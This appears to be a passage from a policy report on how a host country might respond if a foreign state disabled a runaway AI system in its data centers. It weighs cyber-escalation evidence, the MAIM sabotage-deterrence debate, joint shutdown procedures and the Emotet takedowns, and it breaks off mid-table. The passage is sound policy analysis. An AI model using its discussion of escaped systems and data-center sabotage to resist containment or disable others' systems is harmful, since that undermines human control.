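Press coverage concentrated on the options that Stokes discusses in the body of the report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that the country behind in the race could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems," through physical infiltration or cyberattack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* uses the same quotation but introduces it with "the US should," which turns an option into advice. According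 to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes also said at an online event that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. That goes a little further than an exercise but is still some way from calling for a strike.

Stokes expected China's reaction to depend on the method of attack. He thought cyberattacks on AGI systems might not provoke large-scale retaliation because, as the Bulgarian site Dir.bg quotes him, states already accept them to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war. He called missiles and bombs the most dangerous option and said bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China had never crossed. A host might well draw the same distinction. The pessimistic view would then be much stronger for a physical strike than for a network intrusion.

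The report is a poor guide to an emergency takedown in one respect, because its scenario exercise is about stopping a rival from getting ahead. That is sabotage, even if the saboteur also worries about safety. But a host that has read about such plans will find it harder to believe a later claim that a takedown was for everyone's good.

### The Chinese reply

In September, *Global Times*, a newspaper published by the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, called the CNAS report highly inflammatory. Its commentary said talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism." It noted that both countries have nuclear weapons and said the meaning of a strike on Chinese data centers "needs no elaboration." It did not mention that the same report had recommended diplomatic channels with China.

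The commentary also emphasized CNAS's close ties to the American government. Kurt Campbell, who helped found it, later worked in the White House, and the newspaper warned that officials moving between think tanks and government could carry such ideas into policy. On 4 September, Guancha, a Chinese news site, similarly described the proposal as a way to turn an imagined technology into a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure, and as a push from technological competition toward a shooting war.

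A commentary in a state-run newspaper shows which arguments the party's editors are willing to print and gives some idea of what the Chinese public would hear after an attack. It does not commit the government to anything. Officials may tolerate a fierce article because it lets them express anger without making a threat they would have to carry out. *Global Times* often uses harsher language than Chinese diplomats do. The piece also does not say how China would retaliate, or whether it would treat a hacked data center the same way as a bombed one.

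*Global Times* was also answering a proposal to hold China back, and it never considered what Beijing should do about a Chinese AI system that had escaped its operators. But it warned that the global digital order would collapse once supercomputers, power grids or communications hubs in any country could be labeled a "strategic threat," and that complaint would still apply to an escaped system. A host might accept that A had acted in good faith and still refuse to let foreigners decide which of its facilities were too dangerous to leave running.

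### How often leaders act on such fears

The pessimistic view explains why a host would have reasons to fear an attack, but it offers little evidence about how often leaders act on such fears. Jervis and Acton identify pressures toward escalation, but other pressures may outweigh them, as they did in the best-known nuclear false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's aides opened the briefcase from which he could authorize a launch, but he waited. These cases are only partly reassuring, because few people would have survived to study a false alarm that led to nuclear war, and because neither case involved any actual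 damage, whereas B would have a real outage to explain.

Much of the work on entanglement also consists of Americans estimating what Russians and Chinese would fear. The Carnegie Endowment once asked Russian and Chinese teams to study the problem because the debate had been almost exclusively American. Governments have often shown restraint after cyber operations, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest versions of the pessimistic view. Perkovich and Levite caution, however, that limited experience with cyber weapons in conflict makes it difficult to judge their potential for escalation confidently, a caution that applies to optimists as well as pessimists.

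## The view that states usually absorb cyber operations

The optimistic view is that if A disabled the AI system by hacking, B would probably absorb the attack. B's ministers might protest, expel diplomats or hack something of A's in return, but they would be unlikely to use force. This view is based on how governments have behaved over two decades of hacking each other's networks, and on experiments in which people chose how to respond to hypothetical attacks.

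### The record of restraint

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and their colleagues compiled data on cyber incidents between rival states. They found that from 2000 to 2014 rivals tended to respond only to the less severe incidents, and that the responses were usually within one step of the original incident in severity, according to *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019). In a Cato Institute study quoted by the Washington Post in 2019, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen wrote, "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them."

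Some of these operations did serious damage. In 2015 hackers cut the power to 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. NotPetya, malware that Russia released in 2017, spread around the world and cost companies an estimated $10 billion. Borghard and Lonergan note that no victim had declared even the most expensive attacks an act of war.

Beckerman (2022), in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?*, examines Shamoon, a 2012 cyberattack that ruined about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company and that American officials linked to Iran. Saudi Arabia and Iran were bitter rivals who backed opposite sides in other countries' conflicts, so if hacking easily led to war, it might well have done so here. The Saudis did not respond with force, and Beckerman found no case up to 2022 in which a cyber operation had escalated to physical conflict between states. However, she suspects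 that operations threatening a leader's political survival could be unexpectedly provocative. That exception could matter in B if the outage humiliated ministers who had promised to protect the country's data centers.

Even skeptics accept much of this record. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) count themselves among the pessimists because cyber operations have grown steadily more aggressive, but they acknowledge at least as much evidence that cyber capabilities reduce crises as that they cause or intensify them. Both claims can be true, since victims who tolerate one intrusion may encourage the next, and the danger for A is that B may already have tolerated several.

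### Why governments hold back

Hacking usually does less lasting harm than bombing. A victim with backups can often restore what it lost. Borghard and Lonergan found no report of a death directly caused by a cyberattack as of 2019. They used Hurricane Sandy, which left 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, to estimate how much harm a large cyberattack could do. About 50 people died because of the long outages, far fewer than even a limited military campaign can kill.

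Governments also seem to regard their own hacking as milder than force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United States responded with a limited cyber operation rather than air strikes. Officials who consider hacking the moderate option may be more likely to see it that way when another country hacks them, though people often judge their own actions more kindly than other people's.

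A state may also absorb an attack because it doesn't know whom to punish. A Cato Institute chapter from late 2013 describes a hypothetical major cyberattack on American infrastructure that looks like Iran's work. The attacker could also be a group sympathetic to Iran, a rogue Iranian faction, or a third country that wanted to frame Iran. Investigators might need weeks or months to be confident who was responsible, and that delay gives anger time to subside. A government that retaliated sooner would look like an aggressor to much of the world.

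Retaliation in kind is also hard to arrange at short notice. Hackers have to get into a suitable target, and well-defended networks can take months to enter. Malware that works on one system may do nothing to another. Tools also stop working as defenders repair the flaws that the tools exploit. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its capabilities "rarely last 6 months." Using a tool tends to expose it, and the government may also lose a valuable source of intelligence.

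This last reason is less comforting than the others because it explains only why B might not hack A back. Borghard and Lonergan warn that if the stakes are high and a government is determined to escalate, it could turn to conventional weapons because it lacks good cyber options. They expect this to be rare, since a single cyber incident seldom does enough harm to make a government want to escalate.

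### Experiments on the means of attack

If leaders hold back only because most hacking does little damage, a very damaging operation should provoke them as much as a bombing. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the means of attack matters apart from its effects, in a survey experiment with almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labor market. Each participant read about an attack on US infrastructure. The design in Schneider (2018) has nine versions of an attack on a power plant, combining three means (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, loss of life and nuclear fallout).

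Support for retaliation did depend on the means of attack. Kreps and Schneider reported on the political science site Good Authority that 42 percent of participants supported air strikes in response to a hypothetical cyberattack that killed thousands of Americans, compared with 55 percent if the attack was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear. They suggested that people may find it hard to imagine hackers killing thousands, or may be less frightened when there are no bombs to see. Most emergency takedowns would presumably kill few people or none, so support for air strikes might be much lower than 42 percent.

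Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave also surveyed Americans, and The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports that support for harsh retaliation rose with the damage. Participants thought billions of dollars in losses deserved about the same response as several deaths. The attacker's stated reason, and whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military, mattered less than the fact of the attack. This is a problem for A, which would rely on its reason to distinguish the takedown from sabotage. But a claim to have saved the victim's own citizens from a catastrophe is an unusual reason for an attack, and people might give it more weight.

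Two other experiments suggest that support for retaliation depends on what people know about the attack. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, which had 2,025 American participants, people were less willing to retaliate when they were less sure who was responsible, but they gave the benefit of the doubt to rivals less often than to allies. Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023) found that the covertness of an attack affected support for retaliation more than its means or the damage it caused.

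Later results from the same two researchers partly contradict the optimistic view. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. The researchers varied whether the attack was armed or cyber, and whether the attacker was Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor. Cadets were more likely to escalate after attacks that were easier to deny, which included the cyberattacks, but they chose less intense responses than they did to open attacks.

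This result may partly reflect how the researchers counted escalation. An armed response to a cyberattack counted as escalation, while an armed response to an armed attack could count as proportional. A cadet who always wanted to send the air force would therefore have counted as escalating after the cyberattack but not after an open attack by Iran's army. This problem does not affect the finding that cadets chose milder responses. Evidence from future officers is also valuable because they tend to be more hawkish than civilians and some will help plan real responses.

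In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults to judge possible military strikes. Cyberattacks were the most popular kind of weapon, ahead of conventional ones, even when expected casualties and effectiveness were the same. This supports the idea that people see hacking as relatively clean. But the participants were imagining attacks by their own country, and might have been less accepting of a cyberattack on the United States.

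### War games and simulated crises

Most ministers have more information than survey participants and more to lose. War games try to recreate that position by having players make decisions as a crisis develops. Jensen and Valeriano's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019) summarizes Schneider's study of American war games involving government officials between 2011 and 2016. The officials were reluctant to escalate and used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, partly because they worried that hacking might increase the risk of nuclear war. Kreps and Schneider add that American decision-makers in crisis games were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with military force.

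This only partly supports the optimistic view. The officials showed restraint after cyberattacks, but if they avoided hacking because they thought it could lead to nuclear war, they considered some cyber operations very provocative.

The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a crisis game in which the players playing China preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. In a follow-up survey of 800 people, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose offensive escalation.

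Jensen and Valeriano then ran a larger experiment in the United States, Russia and Israel with the polling company YouGov. About 1,000 adults in each country advised an imaginary state, Green, in a crisis with its rival, Purple. To make escalation tempting, the researchers gave both states nuclear weapons and a territorial dispute. They randomly varied whether a cyber incident had started the crisis and whether Green could use cyber operations in response.

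| Country | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

*How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) bases its argument on an experimental war game. In each country, the share of participants choosing to escalate varied by less than three percentage points across the four versions of the crisis, so a cyber incident did not seem to make people much more aggressive than another kind of trigger did. Russians were more likely to de-escalate if they had cyber options, and Americans were more likely to recommend a show of military force without them. This suggests that hacking sometimes takes the place of something worse.

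Fischerkeller disputes this view in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, pointing out that no two nuclear-armed states of similar strength have ever used cyber operations against each other during a military crisis. In a version for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the US government, he writes that claims about de-escalation are "extrapolations rather than direct findings," because the studies were not designed to test them. His criticism is fair, because evidence that people sometimes prefer to respond by hacking is fairly weak evidence of how a government feels after being hacked.

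### When force did follow

In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. Healey and Jervis call this the main publicly known case of a physical response to cyberattacks. But Israel gave a warning, the building was empty when it was hit, and the two sides were already exchanging fire. Borghard and Lonergan add a 2015 American drone campaign against Islamic State hackers. Neither target was a state, and neither could do much to escalate in return. The two cases show that governments are willing in principle to bomb hackers, but not that a government would take the much larger risk of bombing another country over a hack.

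Cyber operations that form part of a wider war are a more serious problem for the optimistic view. Examples include Russia's attack on Viasat's modems and the hacking that accompanied conventional attacks in the 2025 conflict between Iran and Israel. Ukraine fought back in 2022 because Russia had invaded, so the Viasat case doesn't show whether Ukraine would have used force over the modems alone.

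An outage can be the first sign of an invasion, as the Viasat outage was, but whether B's officers should read it that way depends on what else is happening. Most cyber operations are not followed by anything worse, so in quiet times an outage alone should not make B think that war is likely. That record is much less relevant if A's troops are massing on the border. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that studies find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, but that analysts particularly worry about a state discovering, during a crisis, that a rival has broken into its nuclear command network. That case is dangerous because it combines an intrusion with a crisis and a vital target.

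### How far the evidence applies to AI data centers

Few of these operations took away much of a country's strategic computing. Shamoon ruined computers at one company, and NotPetya's damage was spread across many companies and countries. Even Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges, destroyed at most about 10 percent of Iran's enrichment capacity. A foreign takedown could do far more concentrated damage, because a smaller country might keep nearly all its advanced AI chips in one or two buildings, much as Yandex concentrated its supercomputers at Sasovo. If A disabled those buildings, B could fear that it could no longer compete in a technology its future strength depended on.

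Borghard and Lonergan report that the overwhelming majority of known state cyber operations were for intelligence or espionage. Governments expect to be spied on and usually spy on others, so their tolerance of espionage is weak evidence that they would tolerate an operation that disabled their army's logistics software.

Many incidents are missing from the data because they stayed secret. Some victims may have repaired the damage without retaliating, which would make restraint even more common than it appears in the data, but others may have retaliated in secret. Most attackers have also probably avoided the operations that seemed most likely to start a war, so the calm responses partly reflect the attackers' caution. In an emergency, however, A might carry out an operation that a cautious government would have rejected.

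The reasons for restraint would also apply only in part. Hacking is easier to forgive when the victim can undo the damage, but A would not want B's company to restart the dangerous AI system. A might delete the model's weights and backups, or keep the machines offline until B agreed to act. The loss of the AI system could be permanent even if B's logistics software was running again the same day. And if A explained its action immediately, B would not need weeks to work out who was responsible, so its leaders would have to respond while still angry.

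The record is still of some use. If A broke in and briefly halted one company's AI system without harming other tenants, the takedown would resemble many operations that governments have absorbed, and the host state would probably not respond with force. The more machines A disabled, the longer they stayed down, or the worse the crisis at the time, the less A could infer from the record.

### Physical strikes

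The evidence for restraint does not cover missiles or bombs. Borghard and Lonergan's explanation depends on hacking lacking the violence of conventional weapons, and the Valeriano data covers only cyber incidents. Kreps and Schneider's comparison suggests that a physical strike would provoke more anger than a hack. Other countries' calm responses to hacking therefore give a government planning to bomb a data center in B no reason to expect a similar response.

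A cyber operation can also do physical damage, for example if an intruder shuts off the cooling and the chips overheat. According to Allison and colleagues, the general legal view is that a victim may use force in self-defense only if the cyber operation has physical effects, though some experts now think severe disruption of infrastructure could be enough. A host could more easily justify retaliating for burned-out machines than for a deleted program. But the Kreps and Schneider results suggest that its public would still be somewhat less eager for air strikes than if a missile had destroyed the machines.

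## The view that threats of sabotage can be made predictable

Governments gave their rivals no notice of past cyber operations, so the victims had to work out afterwards what each one meant. If A and B had agreed beforehand which AI projects each might disable, and by what means, B's officers would have a less frightening explanation than invasion for a disabled data center. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, could bring about such an understanding. Its main purpose is to slow a race between great powers, so any improvement in how a host interprets sabotage would be a by-product.

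### How MAIM would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed MAIM in March 2025. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They predicted that great powers would disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks, before the rival could finish it. If the rival kept control of the AI, it could develop weapons that overwhelmed everyone else, and if it lost control, every country would be in danger.

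The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely on their own. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a recursion could give one country superintelligence and leave its rivals far behind. They also think it raises the risk of losing control, because AI systems would design their successors with very little human oversight.

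States would respond in steps, known as an escalation ladder. They would start with espionage to learn what the rival is building, then move to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and then to open cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centers would come later, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat them as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes a similar "Threat of Sabotage" regime, adds attacks on the supply of AI chips. It argues that the regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it.

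Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed measures to stop the threats from starting a war by accident. States would announce their escalation ladders and discuss which projects they considered intolerable. They would build AI data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening them so heavily that rivals became alarmed. They would also open their AI work to some outside checking, such as AI-assisted inspections. According to *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025), Hendrycks and his coauthors wrote that distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary ones would "reduce the risk of maiming datacenters that merely run consumer-facing AI services."

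The proposal is partly a forecast that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone has planned for it, and partly a recommendation that they do so under rules. Only the recommendation offers B much reassurance, because sabotage without rules would leave its ministers as uncertain as before.

### What B would gain from knowing the rules

Suppose A has told B that it will halt any AI program in B that begins a recursion, starting with a network intrusion against that program alone. If the program then stops, B's ministers can compare what happened with what A said it would do. They also have some idea of what A will do next and how to prevent it.

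In the earlier example, B should go on alert once it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 5 percent. A's announcement gives B a likely explanation for the outage other than war, which might lower its estimate below that level.

Small steps would also leave time to talk. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage against an American project, so the two governments could negotiate before anything worse happened. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that if other communication fails, the rival learns from the early escalations themselves that it has crossed a line.

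That works only if B believes that A is following the ladder. A state planning an invasion could begin with an intrusion that looked like the ladder's first step, and well-established rules would make the disguise more convincing. B would probably relax only if nothing else, such as troop movements, suggested a war.

Housing AI systems and military software in separate buildings might reassure B more than any announcement. Delaney suggests that governments that favor MAIM should put AI data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure. If the dangerous AI system had a building to itself, A could disable it without touching B's fuel and ammunition software, and B's duty officer would have no military outage to explain. Distance from a city would not be enough, since an army can rent space in a remote data center too. B would also have to arrange its buildings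 partly to suit a rival that might attack them.

### Whether rivals could see the trigger

Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, doubts that the United States and China could reliably judge each other's progress. They can track chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. AI work may also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it.

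He worries about mistakes in both directions. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was pulling ahead, and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing project. Or they might miss a real breakthrough and let China become dominant. Since missing a breakthrough could be disastrous, each side would lean toward acting early, and each would know that the other felt the same pressure.

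Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They add that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to respond. They also say that transparency measures would improve everyone's information. They are right that governments would spy on each other's AI projects even without MAIM, but a mistaken report does more damage when a government already has a plan for sabotage.

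A false alarm would also be especially hard to explain to the host. In Arnold's example, Chinese officials would know that the chips were for cloud computing, so they would know that the American reason for the attack was false. They might well conclude that the Americans had invented it.

### Where the line falls

A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, but AI tends to improve gradually. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, describes a "salami slicing problem," in which a country approaches superintelligence through steps that are each too small to justify an attack. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the original proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also worry about the lack of an obvious threshold. They fear that each country would watch the other with near paranoia, producing what Mazarr,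 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes as a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable threshold and that deterrence does not require a precise one. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but they expect regular talks to make vague thresholds clearer. The absence of an attack on the grid is weak evidence that vague threats deter, because rivals may have had many other reasons not to attack it.

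Delaney partly agrees with them. He points out that NATO countries have no bright line for shooting down Russian aircraft, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would respond. But he thinks even a recursion is a fuzzy threshold, because AI systems may take over research gradually.

Vagueness that helps deterrence could still leave a host confused after an attack. A country that is unsure where the line is may stay well away from it, which is what the threatening state wants. But if that state acts, the host cannot easily tell whether it crossed the line or whether its rival is attacking for another reason. Those who expect the attack itself to make this clear assume that the host will interpret it correctly, which the pessimists doubt. For MAIM to make a disabled data center less alarming, the two sides would need clearer rules than they need for deterrence alone.

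### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, citing the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, add that a country might be too frightened of nuclear retaliation to carry out its threat. The rival might also believe the threat and still not change its behavior. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND commentary argued that halting a program leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the country might as well keep going.

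Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are vulnerable. The largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to build underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and attacks on the chip supply chain could stop production for months or years. Even a rival determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection. If it also refused to negotiate, other countries would have good evidence of its intentions.

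Critics often compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, shows where the comparison fails. Suppose a nuclear power is considering a first strike. Success would be worth V and has probability π, failure would bring retaliation that costs D, and the attempt has an upfront cost I. Striking pays only if V is greater than

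V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, V has to exceed 102 when the strike has an even chance of success, and 910 when the chance is one in ten. The more certain retaliation is, the larger V has to be, and both countries can survive by waiting. However, the paper assumes that a country that controls a superintelligence would dominate its rivals completely, leaving them unable to retaliate. Waiting would then be dangerous, and a threat to punish that country afterwards would not deter it.

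Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They describe it as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. It therefore does not depend on surviving an attack and retaliating, or even on knowing who carried out the sabotage. But a threat of preemption is harder for a host to tolerate, because the host has to expect that a rival may act first, perhaps on a mistaken report, while a country that waits under nuclear deterrence can expect not to be attacked.

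### Retaliation and dispersal

The target might also refuse to tolerate sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits to massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its AI projects and hides their progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination on red lines and escalation ladders. A host that had made such a commitment would find it hard to ignore even a small intrusion, because its leaders would look weak.

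Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the country seeking dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage can be a proportionate form of self-defense. They admit that most people do not yet see it that way, but expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument may persuade third countries, but a host is less likely to accept that its own AI project was an act of aggression. *Global Times*' furious response to the CNAS report suggests that Chinese attitudes have not changed much so far.

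A physical strike could also be mistaken for a nuclear attack. Delaney writes that China does not seem able to use its long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, for a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. Even if China's announced escalation ladder listed a conventional missile strike as the next step, American officers would have to decide whether to believe it while the missile was in the air.

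Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM dynamics will delay AI development by at least six months. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then resort to effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show how the whole sequence can be unlikely even if each step is more likely than not.

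A country could also spread its AI work over many sites or move it into protected ones. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting AI projects would take enough time and effort to slow them down, and they want states to agree not to protect them excessively.

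Two of the RAND critics have since recommended the reverse. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and harden AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the American AI industry more resilient to deter conflict. B might well stay calmer after an outage if it were sure that no single attack could ruin it. But the same defenses would make a runaway AI system in B harder to stop by mild means, and could push A toward force in an emergency.

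### Claiming an emergency after threatening sabotage

A country that had announced it was ready to sabotage rivals would struggle to convince one of them that it had acted only to stop a dangerous AI system. MAIM makes the problem worse because the same recursion could lead to dominance or to loss of control, and fear of either would justify the same attack. If A disabled B's most advanced AI project during a recursion, it would both remove a danger and set back a competitor. B could believe that the danger was real and still suspect that A mainly wanted to set it back.

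The suspicion would be weaker if the AI system had little strategic value, or if A had promised in advance to accept the same treatment. A history of small, accurately explained interventions that followed A's own rules would also support its claim, but one attack on an ordinary cloud service could discredit that claim for years.

On the other hand, A and B might already have a list of limited actions, officials who knew each other from the talks, and inspection results for the data center. A would then not have to improvise a response at short notice, and B could check at least some of A's explanation against information both sides already had.

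MAIM's ladder suits a contest that unfolds over months, but A might have only hours. If A skipped the early steps and cut the power, B would see A breaking its own rules and might reasonably assume the worst about A's intentions. A and B could agree on a separate emergency rule that let either go straight to the narrowest action that would halt an AI system nobody controlled. They could add the same exception to Mazarr's promise not to attack AI projects, which an emergency takedown would otherwise break. But a state planning sabotage would have a strong reason to claim that the exception applied.

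## The view that the host should do the disabling

A rival that claims an emergency exception still needs the host to believe the claim. B's ministers would avoid much of that problem if they shut the AI system down themselves, either at A's request or in a joint operation. An outage that B's own government ordered can't be the start of a foreign attack, and the duty officer who lost the logistics system could learn the reason with a phone call.

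B also has powers that A lacks. It can order the operator to stop a program, demand its records and send engineers into the building. It can also find out who else uses the building and move the army's software to another site first. A might learn about that software only after cutting it off. But one part of a government doesn't always know what another part is doing. Under rules like Britain's, which would hide the most sensitive tenants from the regulator, a technology ministry could accidentally switch off work being done for its own country's intelligence service.

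### How a joint shutdown would run

Suppose A takes its suspicions to B's government, which is a potential adversary but also the only government that can lawfully send someone into the data center. A has to decide how much evidence to share. B needs enough to find the right machines, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests tracing an AI system through its IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. But A's best evidence may come from spying on B, and A could lose the source by sharing it. Participants in the crisis exercises behind RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* faced a similar choice, between sharing intelligence only with a few trusted allies and sharing it broadly, including with potential adversaries.

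The host can investigate the alarming activity itself by reading the operator's logs, questioning the engineers and looking at what the machines are doing, which would be hard for the foreign state to do from abroad. This protects both countries from the foreign state's mistakes. If the activity turns out to be a customer's harmless test, the host can explain that before anyone loses service. But the foreign state would have to take the host's word for it unless the host shared some of the logs.

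B and the operator also choose what to stop. They could halt one program, close the customer's account, disconnect a few racks from the network or power down a whole hall. A may know more about how the AI system behaves, but B is better placed to know how each option would affect the other tenants. Even if the two governments agree about the danger, they could disagree about which option to use. An outage in B would do little harm to A, so A might ask B to shut down more than is necessary, while B might choose a measure too narrow to stop the AI system.

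Both governments can check whether the disabling worked. B's officials can inspect the machines, and A can see whether the AI system has stopped operating outside B. A would learn more if its engineers could enter the data hall, but B would be reluctant to let them into a building that its army uses. B could limit their access by escorting them only to the affected racks.

The decision to restart also belongs to B, and the company will probably press for an early restart. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which halts the incident, from "threat neutralization," which removes its cause. If a government lifts containment before removing the cause, he argues, the danger can return to nearly its previous level. He suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until someone has verified that the threat is gone. B could restore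 the logistics software and any hospital records early and leave the AI system's machines until last. A has little influence once the machines are off, so it should try to settle the restart conditions before the shutdown.

### Emotet

Police forces already disable servers in other countries by asking the local police to do it. One of their largest targets was Emotet, malicious software that appeared in 2014 and spread through email attachments. Its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, who used it to steal data or install ransomware. According to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, Emotet appeared to have infected about 1.6 million computers worldwide between April 2020 and January 2021.

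German police began investigating Emotet in August 2018, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021). They found servers in Germany, and the data on them led to more servers elsewhere in Europe. They got further data through mutual legal assistance, in which one country's prosecutors formally ask another's for help. Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners spent nearly two years mapping the network, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*.

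The takedown began on 26 January 2021. German officers seized 17 servers in Germany, and authorities in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized servers on their own territory at Germany's request. WeLiveSecurity (2021) reports that, by the British agency's count, about 700 of the servers that controlled infected computers went offline.

The police were also careful about what they changed. On servers in their own countries, they replaced the Emotet software with a file they had written. Infected computers downloaded the file during a routine Emotet update, and it cut them off from the criminals. It left the owners' data alone and did not remove other malicious software. Some of the servers that spread Emotet were ordinary web servers whose owners, like innocent tenants in a data center, apparently did not know criminals were using them. The FBI informed more than 20 hosting companies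 in the United States about such machines and told the authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of compromised addresses there.

In the Emotet operation, then, only some host states acted for themselves. The police seized servers only where the local authorities took part, but their file reached infected computers in the United States "and elsewhere," presumably including countries that had no role in the operation. This suggests that governments may tolerate a small change made from abroad if it removes something harmful and changes nothing else. It is much weaker evidence of how they would react if a foreign government switched off machines that a tenant wants to keep using.

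### Operation Endgame

Some of Emotet's operators went on to build new criminal networks, so the investigation continued, leading in May 2024 to Operation Endgame, which France, Germany and the Netherlands initiated. Two EU bodies coordinated the work: Europol, which supports police forces, and Eurojust, which helps prosecutors in different countries work together. According to Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024), the preparation included five coordination meetings and a series of formal legal requests. Countries use such meetings to share information, resolve legal problems and agree on what each will do, according to Eurojust's *Coordination meetings and centres*. During the operation, Eurojust ran a center from which officials managed the simultaneous actions.

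Krebs on Security (2024) lists ten countries where servers went down that May, including Bulgaria, Romania and Switzerland. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Hits Botnet, Ransomware Networks* lists nine of the ten as leaders or supporters of Operation Endgame. So even in a very large operation, the host country's authorities were almost always involved.

The table's figures for later phases come from Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) and *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

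| Takedown | Servers | Main countries taking part |
|---|---|---|
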